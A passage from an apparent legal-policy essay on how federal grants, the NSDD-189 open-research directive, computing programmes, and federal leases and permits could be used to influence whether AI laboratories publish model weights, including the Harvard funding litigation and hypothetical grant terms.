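Officials can also threaten existing grants to obtain something the grants never required. In April 2025, the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of demands about its governance and academic practices, citing antisemitism. Harvard refused, and the administration froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants. In September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She found retaliation, unconstitutional conditions and coercion, according to the American Council on Education, which supports Harvard in the appeal. *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026) reports that she saw little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews.

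Her October *Judgment* (2025) permanently bars the government from freezing, ending or refusing grants to Harvard in retaliation for protected speech. The ban on refusals matters because a laboratory often fears losing its next grant more than its current one. The government appealed, but by then Harvard had received most of the money it was owed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Appeals Order Restoring $2.7 Billion in Funding to Harvard*.

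At the appeal hearing in Boston on 5 October 2026, the government argued mainly that Harvard had sued in the wrong court. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, telling the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money". He argued that Harvard's right to the money comes from its grant agreements, so only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government, could order payment. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes close questioning by Judge Sandra Lynch, who suggested that the administration did not want to deal with the law and facts of the case. No ruling was publicly known by early December.

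A Supreme Court order from August 2025 gives some support to the government's argument that Harvard's suit belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. By a one-vote margin, the Court suspended the part of a trial judge's order that restored about $800 million in grants the NIH had canceled, but left in place the part against the agency's new funding guidance. In her *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025), Burroughs explained that the researchers in that case had argued only that the agency acted arbitrarily, while Harvard argued that the government had violated the First Amendment. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear such a claim or order officials to stop future retaliation. Burroughs acknowledged that the Supreme Court might not accept the distinction.

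If the government wins on this point, a laboratory that lost a grant because it published weights might have to seek its money in a court that could not consider its First Amendment claim. It could then lose there because the grant's terms let the agency end the project at will. An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to include such terms in discretionary grants where the law allows.

Harvard also had unusually good evidence because the administration put its demands in writing and announced the cuts. A small AI group whose renewal application failed after it ignored a phone call would have far less evidence.

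### The directive on open research

Executive policy gives scientists some protection that does not depend on the First Amendment. On 21 September 1985, President Reagan issued NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that little of it came from universities and open scientific communication. Reagan decided that the products of federally funded "fundamental research" should remain unrestricted as far as possible.

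The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes industrial development and other work whose results are ordinarily kept private for commercial or security reasons. If national security requires control of the research, the agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

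Weights that a university group trained for a scientific study and intended to publish would probably count as a product of fundamental research. A company's commercial model probably would not, even if the company planned to give it away, because the directive covers federally funded work at universities, colleges and laboratories. The directive's exception for statutes also weakens its protection. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued soon after the directive appeared that it contained a loophole. An agency might cite export control law, for example, though the exclusion for published technology would make that difficult.

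Later administrations reaffirmed the policy in November 2001 and again in a Defense Department memorandum, according to *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU). But agencies have not always followed it. In the early 2000s, AAU and COGR, which represents research universities on funding rules, collected examples. Their *Restrictions on Research Awards* describes a significant increase over three years in award terms that limited publication or required approval before foreigners could take part. A 2008 follow-up, also titled *Restrictions on Research Awards*, found universities still raising the same concern. The policy is a presidential directive to agencies, so a university probably could not enforce it in court, and any president could withdraw it.

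Export rules exempt fundamental research, so they often do not apply to universities, but a university that accepts a limit on publication may lose the exemption (BNA, 2003). It might then need licences before some of its foreign students could work with controlled technology. For an AI group with many foreign doctoral students, needing licences could be a bigger problem than the publication limit.

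Some universities refuse such money as a matter of policy. Stanford's *Openness in Research* bars grants that keep the university from disclosing research results, with a few exceptions. But a wealthy university can turn down a grant more easily than a small one. The heart institute also replaced Stanford in only a week.

### How much Washington provides

The best-documented federal grant for open-weight models supports publishing them. In August 2025 the NSF committed $75 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and Nvidia added $77 million. The money is for building fully open models for scientists, with published weights, training data and code. Keeping the weights private would defeat the purpose of the award.

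The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers computing time, data and software. The NSF started it as a pilot with other agencies in January 2024, a year after a federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years. The pilot began with much less and relied heavily on donations, including $30 million worth of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. One part supports open research, and another serves projects that need extra privacy or security, such as those using medical records. No publicly known rule of the pilot forbids researchers from publishing model weights, and under its general grant terms the NSF expects researchers to share the data and supporting materials from funded work.

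The Genesis Mission could give officials more influence. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data, so researchers can train models and run experiments with them. The department announced about $320 million for the mission that December. It had already announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

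The Genesis order has no general rule requiring or forbidding the publication of weights. It directs the department to write policies on who owns and may license the results, and to make outside partners comply with classification and export rules. Those policies could keep some models closed, especially models trained on restricted government data, but they could also require publication of models meant for all scientists.

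Most of this support is small by industry standards. Meta reported that training the largest of its open Llama 3.1 models in 2024 took about 31 million chip-hours on up to 16,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $62 million, or most of the $75 million that the NSF contributed to Ai2. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, or roughly $75 million every nine hours.

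Nvidia has little need of government computing because it designs AI chips. It also gave more to the Ai2 project than the National Science Foundation (NSF) did. If the NSF withdrew its funding because of a planned model release, Ai2 would lose about half of the announced funding, though Nvidia might replace the lost money.

A laboratory that could use a large part of Solstice for several months would have more computing than Meta used for Llama 3.1. But many scientists share the department's supercomputers, and few projects get most of a machine for that long. For now, officials can use grants and computing time mainly to influence university groups and non-profits, while a company can train a model with more dangerous abilities without either.

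### Land, power and permits

Large developers need land and electricity more than research money. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

President Biden's order of January 2025 would have required companies that leased federal sites for AI data centres to meet government security standards, which covered the weights of models developed there. The order did not forbid companies to publish those weights, and President Trump revoked it in July 2025. It still shows that an administration can write terms about models into a lease.

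A lease of federal land is like a grant of computing time. The government owns the site and can set reasonable terms for its use, and a company that dislikes them can build elsewhere. A lease that barred the company from releasing weights trained at the site would be much easier to defend than one that covered every model the company trained anywhere.

A permit is different because a company may need one to build on its own land. An official deciding whether a company may fill in a wetland for a data centre must apply the criteria in the relevant law, and no known federal permitting law makes the publication of weights one of them. If the official hinted that keeping its next model closed would speed up the permit, the company could object that she had no authority to consider the model. If weights are speech, it could also rely on *Vullo*. But permits are often slow for ordinary reasons,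 so the company would struggle to prove that she had delayed this one deliberately. It might also lose more from six months without a data centre than from withholding one model.

The federal government controls only part of this process. States and local authorities approve many data centres, and utilities decide when to connect them. Federal officials have the most influence over projects that are on federal land or need a major federal permit.

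### Two terms in a grant

Suppose the Energy Department gives a university group $5 million and time on a supercomputer to train a model that designs proteins. Officials worry that the model could help someone design a toxin. The group also uses private donations to train language models on rented computers, and publishes their weights.

The department first considers a term that forbids the group from publishing any weights it trains on government machines. The term is probably constitutional, even if weights are speech, because the department is paying for a particular model and has decided that releasing it is not part of the project. As in *Rust*, the group keeps its freedom outside the funded work. It may still publish its language models and a paper about the protein model.

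The group could cite *Stanford* to argue that a university deserves more protection, but a flat ban on publishing one set of files is not vague and does not let a contracting officer decide which findings are too dangerous. If the department instead let an official approve releases case by case, it would face the objections to official discretion in *Stanford* and *Bernstein*. A fixed delay, such as the 60 days in Adleman's 1980 grant, would be legally safer.

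The department would also need to define which models the term covers. The group might train a model halfway on the government's machine and finish on its own machine, or use the model's outputs to train a second one. The term could reasonably cover direct copies and modified versions. If it covered every later model that benefited from what the researchers had learned, it would recreate the problem that Greene saw in Oyer's case.

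If the project is unclassified fundamental research, NSDD-189 still bars the department from restricting the results unless a statute provides for it. Officials could classify the project before making the award, but then only people with security clearances could work on it, which would exclude most students. They could also argue that the model is a product under development and falls outside the directive. The university might decline the grant in either case.

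The second possible term forbids the group to publish any weights while the grant lasts, including those of the language models, which the department did not pay for. If weights are speech, the term is probably unconstitutional under *Open Society*. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a similar condition, which barred broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials, even editorials paid for with private money.

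As with the Pentagon's contract terms, the department could probably justify a narrower condition covering models that use its data or methods, but not a ban on releasing unrelated models. Its case would be stronger if it let the group publish through a separate affiliate.

The second term could survive if publishing weights is conduct rather than speech. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities that kept out military recruiters, a condition that reached far beyond any single research project. Many universities opposed the military's policy on gay service members and said the law violated their freedom to disapprove of that policy. As Kraemer and Gostin explain, the Court answered that the law neither stopped universities from speaking nor required them to say anything. A government lawyer could argue that a ban on publishing weights likewise leaves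 the group free to write papers, criticise the department and explain how its models work.
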